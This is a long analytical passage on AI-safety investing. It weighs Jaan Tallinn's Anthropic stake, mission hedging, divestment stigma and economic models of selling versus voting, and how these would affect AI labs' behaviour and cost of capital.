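Each concerned investor can argue that refusing alone would achieve little, even when refusing as a group would achieve a lot. Tallinn has acknowledged that this is a fair criticism of his investments under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017. Under the more familiar causal decision theory, people consider only the effects of their own act and treat everyone else's choices as given. Functional decision theory instead has them choose as if they were deciding what their way of reasoning will conclude wherever that reasoning takes place. If two people are sure to think alike, neither can sensibly plan to invest while hoping that the other refuses.

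An investor's decision to refuse can matter much more if other investors reason the same way. Suppose twenty concerned investors are each deciding whether to join a lab's founding round, and the lab will be delayed by a year if at least fifteen refuse. If the other nineteen decisions are like independent coin tosses, one investor has about a 2 percent chance of determining whether the delay happens. If three of the others think so similarly to that investor that they are bound to decide the same way, the four decisions together have about a 10 percent chance of determining it. If all twenty reason identically, a decision to refuse guarantees the delay.

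The twenty-investor example makes refusal look powerful only if many people think alike, and Wei Dai doubts that they do. He told Tallinn that he did not endorse using functional decision theory here, or related theories, including one he had originated. He thinks the research is too unsettled to apply confidently to human decisions. Because people differ in their tolerance for risk, their ethical beliefs and their opinions of one another's motives, he suspects that the group whose choices are correlated with one person's is tiny. It might include little more than copies of that person in other possible universes. He had relied instead on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics.

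Tallinn apologised for misdescribing his view. He explained that he uses the theory's name loosely, to mean thinking about policies for people in similar positions rather than about single acts. He still thought that he and Wei Dai plausibly belonged to the same group.

People were asking what would happen if everyone did the same long before functional decision theory, and the question is useful without it. Investors can also influence one another directly by talking, announcing a policy and inviting others to adopt it. Tallinn describes his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he has observed that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute follow similar policies. A small, wealthy group with similar policies could have agreed not to help start another lab. When a critic suggested this, Tallinn again answered that venture firms would have supplied the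 money.

The result also depends on which policy everyone follows. If all concerned investors refused to own any AI lab, indifferent owners would control every lab, which could be worse than the present arrangement if concerned owners have real influence. If all concerned investors funded a new lab whenever the existing ones seemed too reckless, the number of competitors would keep growing. This has already happened to some extent. OpenAI's founders feared what Google might do with DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders later distrusted OpenAI. Each new lab might have seemed a sensible response to the one before, but together they produced the race that worried their backers. The argument from policy is most persuasive in this case, and it doesn't require investors to believe that other minds are copies of their own.

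### Making an industry disreputable

Campaigners against fossil fuels want investors to divest together mainly because this stigmatizes oil companies. They seldom expect selling shares to deprive the companies of money. *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* (2013), a University of Oxford study by Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, concluded that the direct financial effects would probably be small and that stigma posed the greater threat. When churches, universities and eventually large pension funds publicly refuse to own a company, other people start to see ties to it as a liability. Politicians may find the company easier to regulate, talented graduates may work elsewhere, and governments may exclude it from contracts.

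The Oxford researchers reviewed earlier divestment campaigns, including those against tobacco and apartheid South Africa, and found that almost all had helped bring about restrictive laws. It is hard to know how much divestment itself contributed, because campaigners tend to choose industries that are already losing public support, and the same public anger can lead universities to sell their shares and parliaments to legislate.

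Later studies found some effect on public debate. *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse* (Schifeling and Hoffman, 2019) analysed about 42,000 news articles from 2011 to 2015. As the divestment campaign entered the debate, previously marginal ideas such as a carbon tax received more attention and came to seem more legitimate, apparently because the campaign's radical demand made them look moderate. But Congress has never passed a carbon tax.

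The evidence on lending is mixed as well. In *Does the Fossil Fuel Divestment Movement Impact New Oil and Gas Fundraising?* (2021), Cojoianu and colleagues studied 33 countries between 2000 and 2015. Oil and gas companies raised less money at home in countries where more institutions had pledged to divest. Yet banks in countries with many pledges and strict environmental policies provided more finance to oil and gas companies abroad. Stigma may therefore have moved some lending across borders instead of ending it. In 2021, Texas retaliated by ordering its state funds to sell their holdings in financial companies that boycotted the energy industry.

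Hundreds of millions of people use AI products, but popularity alone doesn't protect an industry from stigma. Most people who disapproved of oil companies kept driving. Cheap solar power and batteries helped campaigners by letting politicians restrict fossil fuels without asking voters to give up electricity. For many uses of AI, though, the obvious substitute is another company's AI, so if customers left one lab because they disapproved of it, its competitors could take over the business.

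The harm from AI is also harder to show than the harm from coal. A coal campaigner can point to warming that scientists have already measured, while the worst outcome that AI critics fear has not happened. Alex Lenferna, a philosopher who defends fossil-fuel divestment in *Divest–Invest* (2018), argues that investors should not contribute to serious and unnecessary harm. Cleaner energy makes it easier to call the harm from coal unnecessary, but AI companies can claim that their work will cure diseases and that someone worse would continue if they stopped.

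AI labs may be more exposed than oil companies in one respect, because they depend on a small number of researchers who could easily find other well-paid work, and many of whom already worry about the danger. A campaign that made frontier AI work embarrassing among their friends and former professors could hurt a lab even if its customers never heard of the campaign. But it would most hurt a lab that recruits people by promising to be careful, and least hurt one whose staff don't care what the campaigners think.

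## The case for holding shares to pay for safety work

An investor with no influence over an AI lab can still have a reason to own part of it. If the shares rise, the investor can sell them and give the money to people trying to make AI less dangerous. Jaan Tallinn, who also invests to have a voice, answered critics of his stake in Anthropic in 2025 by saying that his policy was roughly to "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety".

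Tallinn defended the rule with three claims: prominent founders can raise money without him, he gives more when he is richer, and the world needs his giving most if AI advances fast. The first claim, for which the evidence is mixed, is meant to show that his investments do little harm. The second would justify any investment that pays well. Only the third gives a donor a reason to prefer AI shares to other investments with the same expected return.

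The rule has produced a lot of money, at least on paper. Forbes estimates that Tallinn put about $60 million into Anthropic and now owns 1.15 percent of it, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. At the $83 a share that buyers paid when the company listed in November 2026, his stake was worth $15.6 billion. The true figure could be quite different. Tallinn declined to comment, and according to Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic. Teraz może zostać jednym z największych wygranych*, outsiders don't know whether he has already sold some shares. $15.6 billion would pay for about 300 years of technical safety research at the rate of Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the field, which committed $50 million in 2024.

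### A hedge against fast progress

In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, the economist Brigitte Roth Tran (2017) worked out when a charity should own more of a company it opposes than an ordinary investor would. She calls this strategy mission hedging. For example, a foundation that fights lung cancer might buy extra tobacco shares. If smoking increases, the foundation has more work to do, and the shares give it more money for that work. If smoking declines, the shares do badly, but the foundation needs the money less.

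In her model, a foundation first divides its endowment among different assets. An unpredictable event then changes both the value of those assets and the amount of the harmful activity, and the foundation spends everything it has on reducing the harm. Roth Tran asks what happens if the foundation moves a little money from asset k to asset j before the event:

Change in expected utility = a × Cov(U, r_j − r_k) + a × E[U] × E[r_j − r_k]

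Here a is the size of the endowment, r is an asset's return, and U is the good that one extra dollar would do. The last term reflects the usual reason to invest, which is that a higher average return pays for more good work. The covariance term represents the hedge, and it is positive if asset j does better than asset k when an extra dollar does the most good. In that case, the foundation may sensibly accept a lower average return from j.

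The hedge works only if the shares rise when the harm gets worse and a dollar then does more good. Roth Tran gives two reasons why a dollar might do more good then. The damage may accelerate, as when a species loses the last of its habitat, or the remedy may work in proportion to the problem. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades 1 percent of smokers to quit helps more people when more people smoke.

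Her basic model also assumes that buying the shares doesn't increase the harm. She thinks this is reasonable for a foundation that buys a small amount of existing shares in a big listed company. It is much less reasonable for a founding round, where the money goes to the lab. Her argument therefore supports keeping Anthropic shares, or buying them on the stock exchange, better than it supports Tallinn's original investment in 2021. She limits the argument to foundations with a specific cause, and told the American Economic Association that she was not arguing against divestment in general. A pension fund couldn't use the argument, because it has to pay its gains to its members.

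Here is an example with invented numbers. A donor has $100 million and will give it all away in three years. AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Bonds will grow to $110 million either way, while AI shares will be worth $190 million if progress is fast and $30 million if it is slow. Fast progress brings a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and every $10 million of safety work lowers it by 0.3 percentage points. Slow progress brings a 5 percent risk, and every $10 million lowers it by 0.1 points. These effects of safety work are far too large to be realistic, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

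| Invented scenario | Value of shares | Value of bonds | Remaining risk if donor held shares | Remaining risk if donor held bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | $190m | $110m | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| Slow progress | $30m | $110m | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Average | $110m | $110m | 9.5% | 10.3% |

Without any safety work, the average risk would be 12.5 percent. The donor with shares reduces it by 3 percentage points and the donor with bonds by 2.2, although both have the same amount to give on average.

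Now suppose that fast progress leaves too little time for research or new laws to have much effect, so that $10 million removes 0.1 points when progress is fast and 0.3 when it is slow. The donor with shares then removes only 1.4 points on average, while the donor with bonds still removes 2.2. The hedge therefore depends on Tallinn's claim that his giving matters more when AI advances faster. That claim is plausible if money can quickly buy useful work, such as emergency campaigns or tests of existing models, but less plausible for a research programme that needs ten years.

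### When the shares fall and the danger doesn't

A stake in one lab is a hedge against that lab's success, which is not quite the same as fast progress in AI. If another company overtook Anthropic, AI could become more dangerous while Anthropic's shares fell. A serious accident could also push the shares down just when safety organisations most needed money, because governments might restrict the lab's products. The fall in AI shares in September 2026, after Amodei called for a slower pace, was closer to how the hedge is meant to work, because shares fell as caution became more likely.

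Share prices also move for reasons that have little to do with danger. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading, and had fallen as low as $80.01 by the following Tuesday, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, a German market report. Technology shares were falling around the world that week. A donor who had to sell at $80.01 would have had 18 percent less to give than at the first day's close, though AI was no safer.

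Another difficulty is that many donors who worry about AI own the same shares. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), was also an early backer of Anthropic. The available figures for his stake are second-hand and vague. Longterm Wiki estimates it at 0.8 to 2.5 percent, worth $3 billion to $9 billion in January 2026, and reports that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved $500 million of it into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. Its page *Dustin Moskovitz* says that the couple donated more than $600 million in total that year.

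Moving Anthropic shares to a nonprofit should stop Moskovitz from profiting personally from that part of the stake, but how much the nonprofit can spend will still depend on the share price until it sells them.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, which would be $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company plans to put another 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Much of this money may go to global health or other causes, and some of it may never be given. But if even a modest part went to AI safety, the field would have plenty of money if Anthropic succeeded and much less if it failed. An extra dollar might then do the most good after a crash, which would reverse Tallinn's argument.

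*A preliminary model of mission correlated investing* suggests that altruistic donors should eventually put 5 to 20 percent of their investments, adjusted for risk, into assets that pay off when their money matters more. That range applies to donors' combined money, so each donor has to consider what the others own. Anthropic makes up roughly three-quarters of Tallinn's wealth, according to Forbes's figures. One donor could reasonably exceed the range if the others held less, but some other AI safety donors also hold Anthropic.

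### Selling in time

Shares can't pay a researcher's salary until someone sells them. Forge Global's *Anthropic IPO* explains that before the listing, Anthropic shareholders needed the company's approval to sell. The company also did not allow investors to buy through special-purpose vehicles, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, but the offer didn't help outside backers.

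Tallinn admitted in 2025 that illiquidity was "a big constraint to my philanthropy", and that his policy doesn't work well if advanced AI is very close. This is a problem because the hedge is meant to cover a very fast advance. If the donor in the example could sell only half of the shares in time, they would remove 1.5 points of risk instead of 3. They would have to sell at least 74 percent in time to do better than bonds.

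Before Anthropic's listing, shareholders needed the company's permission to sell. Now they have to follow a timetable instead. Existing shareholders received little cash on the day of the listing. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that Anthropic sold 956 million shares and existing holders sold fewer than 24 million, so about 98 percent of the money went to the lab. Most other early shares are subject to a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after a listing.

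How long the lock-up lasts depends on who owns the shares. Employees could sell 10 percent of theirs on the first day, and outside investors with less than 0.5 percent of the company can start selling on 15 December, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, which goes through the prospectus, says that certain holders above 0.5 percent face restrictions for up to 365 days, though they can sell some shares earlier. The co-founders will be able to transfer up to 29 percent of their holdings by mid-May 2027 at the latest, and the rest by November.

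If Forbes is right about Tallinn's 1.15 percent, he is well above the threshold and may have to keep most of his shares until November 2027. CzechCrunch reports that he cannot sell yet. Moskovitz would also be above it if the estimates of his stake are correct, though the shares he moved to the nonprofit might count separately. Selling a stake this large would also take time. At $83 a share, Tallinn's $15.6 billion would be about 188 million shares, almost a fifth of the number sold in the whole offering. Up to 3 billion of other holders' shares could become available by 17 May, so the price may fall before Tallinn can sell.

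When the lock-up ends, keeping the shares will be much more clearly a choice. Waiting has paid well so far. *Anthropic Aktie* gives a split-adjusted price of $3 in early 2024, and the listing price was almost 28 times that. Selling in 2024 to fund safety work, had it been possible, would have been better only if a dollar of that work did about 28 times as much good then as it does now. But another 28-fold rise from the $1.5 trillion listing value would make Anthropic worth about $42 trillion, so a donor who keeps waiting needs a better reason than the returns of the past three years.

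### Whether the money helps

Money from AI shares reduces risk only if the work it funds reduces risk. In the 2025 discussion, a critic asked whether the safety work Tallinn supported had made up for the extra competition his investments may have encouraged. Tallinn agreed that this was an open question and added that "sign uncertainty sucks", meaning it is hard to tell whether some projects do more good than harm. Research that makes a model easier to control may also make it easier to sell. If a donor's projects do more harm than good overall, gains on the shares will fund more of that harm.

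Tallinn's giving had also grown much more slowly than his paper wealth. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of his main channels, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he said that about half of his giving did not appear in those figures. He said illiquidity and cryptocurrency prices had limited his giving. If he can sell freely from late 2027, his giving should rise sharply, provided there are enough good projects to fund.

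Safety organisations that take the money may come to depend on the companies they are supposed to watch. A group that tests Anthropic's models could find a danger serious enough to delay a release, and the delay could lower the value of its donors' shares. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the latest revision of its safety policy, has acknowledged that the company's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofit that might review it, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

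Some groups protect themselves from funders' influence better than others. METR, which evaluates frontier models, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Those categories don't obviously include an outside shareholder like Tallinn, though METR said it usually applies tighter limits. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety and several other groups had no published policy on donations from lab employees.

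Dependence can also influence which groups get money at all. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She has an obvious grievance, and a funder might reject a group for many other reasons. But Coefficient has acknowledged that it holds a large share of the field's funding and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

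Holding shares may also bias donors' own judgement. Wei Dai refused to invest in Anthropic partly to avoid this kind of bias. Planning to give the profits away doesn't remove it, and may make it harder to notice. An ordinary shareholder who opposes a pause in AI development is plainly protecting their own wealth, while a donor can tell themselves that a pause would take money from safety research. Tallinn's support for a pause suggests that donors can resist the bias, but others may be less willing to campaign against their own financial interests.

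A donor can reduce both problems by deciding in advance when to sell and diversifying the proceeds before making grants. Recipients would then have no direct interest in one lab's share price, and the donor couldn't keep finding reasons to wait another year. Anthropic already requires something similar of most employees, who will eventually have to set the number of shares, the price and the date before each sale. Many must wait at least 60 days between making the plan and selling. A donor who copied this rule would give up part of the hedge, because diversified savings would grow less than the lab's shares if AI suddenly accelerated. The donor also couldn't quickly raise extra cash in an emergency.

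## What economic models say about selling and voting

The effect of selling a stake depends on who buys the shares, how the remaining owners vote and how the managers respond. Economists have built models that work out these reactions from a few assumptions. In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) compared selling with voting and favored voting.

In the model, every company is either dirty or clean. A dirty company does harm h to the world, but the harm is spread over so many people that nobody feels it much. A company can avoid the harm by paying a fixed cost, δ. Society gains from this when h is larger than δ.

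Investors differ in how much they care about other people, which is measured by a number, λ. An investor with a λ of 0.05 values a dollar for a stranger as much as five cents for themselves. A purely selfish investor has a λ of zero.

### Why small shareholders vote for the clean option

Suppose the shareholders of a dirty company hold a binding vote on whether it should clean up. Each votes for the result they want, as if their vote will decide it. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of the company votes for the clean option if

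λ × [h − (1 − s)δ] > sδ

The right-hand side is the shareholder's own loss. The left-hand side is how much the shareholder cares about other people, multiplied by the difference between the harm avoided and what the other shareholders pay.

In an invented example, the company does $100 million of harm, cleaning up costs $60 million, and every shareholder has a λ of 0.05.

| Fraction of the company owned | Shareholder's own loss | Value they place on others' gain | Vote |
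|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | $60 | $2 million | Clean |
| 1 percent | $600,000 | $2.03 million | Clean |
| 10 percent | $6 million | $2.3 million | Dirty |
| 100 percent | $60 million | $5 million | Dirty |

With these numbers, anyone who owns less than about 3.5 percent votes for the clean option. The smallest shareholder in the table would do so even with a λ of 0.00001, because they would value other people's gain at $400 and lose only $60. A well-diversified investor, who owns a tiny piece of many companies, needs almost no concern for others to vote this way. If such investors hold most of the votes, the company cleans up whenever h is larger than δ. Shareholders who voted against the clean option also have to pay their part, as with a tax, so nobody can leave the cost to someone else.

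Voters who consider only the harm, and not the cost of cleaning it up, will demand changes that cost society more than they save.

Large shareholders in this model may prefer pollution because they bear more of the cost of preventing it. Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have burned a toxic chemical instead of releasing it into the Ohio River. Burning it would have cost $19 million and prevented about $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned about 20 percent of DuPont, so its share of the cost would have been $3.8 million. The family would have preferred pollution if λ, the weight it put on harm to others, was below roughly 0.01. Someone with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 would have lost 19 cents if DuPont had burned the chemical. The calculation is hypothetical, and Broccardo and colleagues had no evidence that the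 family took part in the decision.

*Exit vs. Voice* concludes that small, diversified shareholders have the best incentives, while large ones are too reluctant to reduce harm. This complicates the case for staying in an AI lab, because a large stake makes managers listen but also gives its owner more to lose from caution.

### Why selling does worse

Now suppose shareholders can't vote, but a fraction m of all investors announce that they will own only clean companies. Shares in dirty companies become cheaper, and some managers clean up to win these investors back. But the lower price also attracts selfish investors, who buy much of what the others sell. The number of companies that clean up is

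mN − m(1 − m)δ/k

Here N is the number of companies, and k measures the discount the remaining investors want for taking on more shares. The value of k is higher when shares are riskier or investors dislike risk more.

Suppose there are 100 companies, cleaning up still costs each one $60 million, and k is $1.2 million. If 20 percent of investors divest, only 12 companies clean up. If the remaining investors are keener to buy, so that k is $480,000, no company does. Estimates differ on how keen they are in reality.

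Even those 20 percent may not want to divest, because they would give up the higher profits of dirty companies and so pay for most of the clean-up they bring about. In the example with 12 clean companies, divesting is worthwhile only for people with a λ of at least 0.73, who care about strangers almost three-quarters as much as themselves. More generally, nobody divests unless the people who care most have a λ × h of at least three-quarters of δ. With $100 million of harm (h) and a $60 million cost (δ), they need a λ of at least 0.45, compared with almost zero for a small shareholder who can vote.

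Selling shares in just one company does even less. If the sellers put their money into other dirty companies, the buyers swap shares with them and prices stay the same. In this model, an investor who sold Anthropic and bought Alphabet would achieve nothing.

Divestors must also convince managers that they won't buy back in. Clean and dirty companies end up with the same share price, but the dirty ones earn more, so once enough companies have cleaned up, divestors are tempted to buy the dirty ones again. If managers expect this, they won't clean up. Large funds that publish their holdings can promise to stay out more believably than private individuals can.

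Divestment can even make society worse off. If cleaning up costs a company $60 million but prevents only $50 million of harm, investors who weigh both figures will vote against it. But as more people divest, each of them gives up less for every company that cleans up, and this personal cost can fall below $50 million. Very altruistic investors may then keep divesting, which leads some companies to spend $60 million to prevent $50 million of harm.

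### When most owners are selfish

Voting fails if most votes belong to people with a λ of zero, who place no value on anyone else's gain. They lose money from a clean-up, so they always vote for the dirty option. The minority who care lose every vote, but if they care enough, they can still get some companies to clean up by divesting. Selling is therefore the better strategy in this case, although it never gets every company to change.

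A selfish minority can sometimes also undo a vote. A company is worth less clean than dirty, so a buyer can offer shareholders slightly more than the current price, take control and reverse the decision. Even shareholders who care may accept, because each expects the takeover to succeed or fail whatever they do. This is less likely now that US companies have strong defences against hostile takeovers.

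The same reasoning applies to employees who refuse to work for dirty companies. Broccardo and colleagues expect a refusal to work to be more effective than a customer boycott when the workers are highly qualified and hard to replace. A researcher who resigns from an AI lab may therefore achieve more than a shareholder who sells, because almost anyone with money can replace the shareholder.

Broccardo and colleagues take people's values as given, which leaves out the main purpose of many divestment campaigns, to change those values. They accept that public exit is better than a shareholder vote at spreading information and putting pressure on people who don't care.

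### Why a threat to sell can work

Hirschman thought that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining might leave. *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2009) works out when a large shareholder's threat to sell is believable. In its model, the shareholder knows things about the company that the market doesn't.

For example, suppose a manager is considering a pet project that would reduce the true value of the shares from $100 to $80. A large shareholder would find out before anyone else. If they sold, other traders would suspect bad news but would also know that the shareholder might just need cash, so the price might fall only to $90. The shareholder would then gain $10 a share by selling at $90 instead of keeping shares worth $80. Because selling would be profitable, the threat to sell is believable, and a manager whose pay depends on the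 share price may drop the project to avoid a sale.

Admati and Pfleiderer found that a large shareholder's threat to sell often makes managers serve shareholders better, but that giving the shareholder more private information doesn't always help. The effect also depends on whether the manager is tempted to do something shareholders dislike or to avoid doing something they want.

Their model is about conduct that hurts the owners. But if an AI lab secretly shortened its safety tests to launch a product sooner, its shares might be worth more than their market price, and a shareholder who found out would have a financial reason to buy rather than sell. The threat to sell works better against carelessness that could ruin the lab itself, for example through a lawsuit or a ban on its main product. Once a lab is listed, insider-trading law may also prevent a director or close partner from selling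 based on what they have learned in private.

Professional investors may also be less willing to carry out the threat to sell. Dasgupta and Piacentino show in *The Wall Street Walk when Blockholders Compete for Flows* that the threat loses credibility when fund managers compete for clients' money, because a sale can look like an admission that the fund should never have bought the shares. Managers with more of their own money in the fund can threaten more convincingly.

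Levit's *Soft Shareholder Activism* (2018) models investors who can only try to persuade a company. In the model, being able to sell their shares helps them persuade it only if their proposal is riskier than the status quo, or if they have no other effective way to apply pressure. A minority shareholder who asks a lab to delay its best product could meet both conditions. But Levit's investors are trying to convince the company that a proposal is good for the company, which is easier than asking it to give up profit for the public's sake.

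### Buying only if the company reforms

An investor can also reward a company for reforming by buying its shares. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2024) compares an investor who refuses to own a harmful company with one who promises to buy its shares if it reforms. Refusing keeps the company small. The promise gives its manager a reason to reform, but the purchase raises the share price, which helps the company raise money and grow.

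Suppose a company would do $90 million of harm if a large investor stayed away, and $110 million if the investor bought in and the company grew. If a reform cut the $110 million by 10 percent, $99 million of harm would remain, so the investor should stay away. If it cut the harm by 40 percent, $66 million would remain, so the investor should promise to buy.

The promised purchase must be large enough to offset the cost of the reform. Suppose the reform costs the company $6 million, and ordinary investors value the company at $30 million less than its expected worth because of the risk. If the large investor buys a fifth of the shares, the discount shrinks by a fifth, or $6 million. A manager who cares only about the share price will therefore reform if the investor promises to buy at least 20 percent of the company.

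In an earlier version of the paper, from 2023, Edmans and colleagues compare the promise to performance pay. Refusing to invest no matter what the company does is like paying a manager a flat salary. They say their results also apply when the investor gives money directly to a company, as a venture fund does with a start-up. The model is therefore relevant to funding rounds at AI labs as well as to shares on the stock exchange.

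An investor who cares only about reducing harm may be unable to make a believable promise to buy a company's shares if it reforms. Once the company has reformed, buying the shares would only help it grow, so the investor would rather break the promise. An investor who also wants to make money has a reason to keep it. Caring more about harm can therefore lead to more harm, unless a fund's published rules force it to buy.

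Another version of *Socially Responsible Divestment*, in which the investor can't commit to future trades, reaches a similar conclusion: companies reform only if the investor's concern for society is neither too weak nor too strong. In the 2024 version, better public information about a company's conduct makes reform cheaper to reward, but in the version without commitment it can discourage reform, because the share price then reflects more of the reform's cost. How useful a lab's safety reports are to investors could therefore depend on whether those investors can commit to future trades.

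Investors often call this kind of conditional buying a "best-in-class" strategy. The model contains only one company, so it can't show how rivals would react, but Edmans and colleagues say that an investor choosing among several should reward the one that has reduced its harm the most, which may not be the one that does the least harm. An investor who applied this to AI might buy shares in a careless lab that had greatly improved its testing rather than a careful one whose testing had stayed the same.

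Replacement money makes any such promise harder to use. In the 2024 model, a profit-seeking trader buys half of the shares that the responsible investor leaves to others. This weakens both strategies, especially a flat refusal. Oehmke and Opp, in *A theory of socially responsible investment*, consider a harder case, in which companies can raise unlimited money from investors who only want profit. They find that a responsible fund can still reduce harm if it will accept a lower return. But the fund has to compare the result with what the company would have done without its money. An AI lab could raise money elsewhere on ordinary terms, so it would agree to extra safety conditions only if the fund's money was cheaper or better in some other way.

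### How well AI labs fit the assumptions

The case for voting assumes that shareholders can order a company to change. Edmans and colleagues point out that no binding vote of the kind Broccardo and colleagues imagine currently exists. Shareholders can vote on directors, and Saint-Jean (2025), in *Exit or Voice?*, finds that pressure from US mutual funds is generally effective, particularly when directors are up for re-election. But investors whose shares carry few votes have little power to threaten directors' seats, and Anthropic has issued share classes with different voting rights. Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge that engagement can be infeasible when one person controls the votes or a company is private. They also warn that founders who expect shareholder pressure may write unequal voting rights into the company's rules from the start.

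Most votes would also have to belong to people who care. Broccardo and colleagues saw an encouraging sign in the share of environmental and social proposals that won a majority at US companies, which rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 20 percent in the first half of 2021. But according to *Why Shareholder Driven Corporate Social Responsibility Failed* (2026), the wider effort by big funds to make companies more responsible failed in the first half of this decade. Savers may care about AI risk, but many of the fund managers who vote on their behalf believe the law requires managers to consider only returns.

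The biggest owners of AI labs aren't small or diversified in the way the model requires. Founders have most of their wealth in one company, and the cloud companies own large stakes and also sell the labs computing power. Jaan Tallinn's reported 1.15 percent of Anthropic would be small enough for a clean vote in the table above, but it makes up about three-quarters of his wealth, so he may mind the loss far more than the model assumes. Pension funds fit the model better, though each has few votes.

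In the model, everyone also knows how much harm the company does and exactly what it would cost to stop, whereas even the experts disagree about both in AI. A lab can test for longer, guard its models better, release them later or stop building more capable ones, but nobody knows how much each choice would reduce the danger. The lab's managers usually know more than its shareholders and may have financial reasons to describe the options in a way that favours a quick release.

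### A small chance of a very large harm

A shareholder who votes on an AI lab's plans can replace h with the harm they expect the proposal to prevent. Suppose a six-month delay would cost a lab $10 billion, and an AI catastrophe would kill eight billion people. If the shareholder values each life at only $1 million, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 800,000.

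Such a large harm weakens one of the model's objections to selling. If a shareholder believes the delay would lower the risk by one in 1,000, the expected harm prevented is $8 trillion. The minimum λ at which divesting could make sense then falls from 0.45 to about 0.001. Nearly everyone who shares this belief and cares at all about other people might be willing to sell. But investors like Michael Burry, who dismiss the warnings as hype, can buy the shares with a clear conscience, and they affect prices in the same way as the model's selfish buyers.

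A catastrophe would also kill the shareholders, whereas the pollution in the model barely affects them. Even a selfish investor might therefore vote for the delay. If they own $10,000 of shares in the lab and the delay reduces the shares' value by 1 percent, they lose $100. If they think the delay would also lower their own chance of dying by one in 10,000, they might well pay $500 for that much extra safety. An investor with $10 billion of shares would lose $100 million for the same reduction in risk, and might refuse.

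But fear of dying doesn't stop people from buying the shares, because one small purchase has almost no effect on the danger. The same selfish investor can vote for a delay and still buy whatever a protester sells.

The share price may not reflect the risk of human extinction either. Extinction would make an AI lab's shares worthless, but also bonds, houses and cash, so the risk gives investors no financial reason to prefer those assets. This weakens the threat to sell, which depends on reckless conduct making the lab's shares a worse investment than others. Investors do have a financial reason to avoid a lab that risks a smaller disaster, which could destroy the lab but leave the rest of the market intact.

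### When caution helps a rival

In the voting model, one company's decision to clean up doesn't affect what the others do. But in a race between AI labs, a lab that slows down may lose customers, researchers and money to a less careful competitor. Suppose two labs create a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both race ahead. If only the more careful one slows down, the other takes the lead and the chance rises to 11 percent. If both slow down, it falls to 4 percent. Shareholders of the careful lab who care deeply about humanity should vote to slow down only if the other lab does too.

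Broccardo and colleagues find that it usually makes no difference whether investors vote on one company at a time or on all of them at once. The choice can matter a great deal when labs are racing each other. A large index fund that owned shares in two competing labs could ask each to slow down on condition that the other did the same. But it would have no vote at a private competitor or one controlled by a foreign state, and competition law might limit what it could ask rivals to agree on.

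A race also changes the effect of rewarding a lab for reform. In the model of conditional buying, a reformed company does more harm as it grows. But a reformed AI lab's growth could make everyone safer if it takes business from a reckless lab. If the reckless lab responds by moving faster, though, the reward could increase the danger. An investor could reduce this risk by offering several labs the same terms and buying only if all of them reformed, but that would require labs that wanted the investment and more money than most investors have.

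## Whether selling or refusing shares would slow a lab

For an investor to slow an AI lab by selling shares, the sale must lower the share price, and the lower price must raise the lab's cost of capital, which is the return that investors expect in exchange for their money. The lab must then respond by raising less money, buying less computing and developing new models more slowly. If the share price hardly moves, the later effects won't follow. An investor who refuses to buy new shares withholds money from the lab directly, but this slows the lab only if nobody else supplies that money.

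### How far a boycott moves the share price

When some investors refuse to own a polluting company, the others will buy its shares only at a discount, which raises the company's cost of capital. *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models this effect using realistic figures. In the model, more than 20 percent of investors had to refuse before any polluter found it worthwhile to reform. At the time, green investors held at most 10 percent of funds.

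Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, found a much smaller effect. They estimated that socially conscious investors hold less than 2 percent of US stock-market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. By their calculation, this raises the avoided companies' cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A company that raised $1 billion would pay about $44,000 more a year.

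The effect is so small mainly because shares in avoided companies rise and fall with the rest of the market, so other investors will swap one kind for the other almost for free. In a simple textbook model, the extra return that the remaining investors require is

γ × σ² × (1 − ρ²) × w × θ/(1 − θ)

Here θ is the fraction of investors who refuse to own the shares, and w is the fraction of the market those shares make up. σ is the shares' volatility, ρ is their correlation with the rest of the market, and γ measures how much investors dislike risk.

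The table uses invented but plausible numbers, with γ set at 3. The avoided quarter of the market has a volatility of 20 percent and a correlation of 0.97 with the rest. The single AI lab makes up 2 percent of the market, with a volatility of 60 percent and a correlation of 0.5.

| Investors who refuse | Extra return on a quarter of the market | Extra return on one AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.004 points | 0.03 points |
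| 20 percent | 0.04 points | 0.4 points |
| 50 percent | 0.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 85 percent | 1 point | 9 points |

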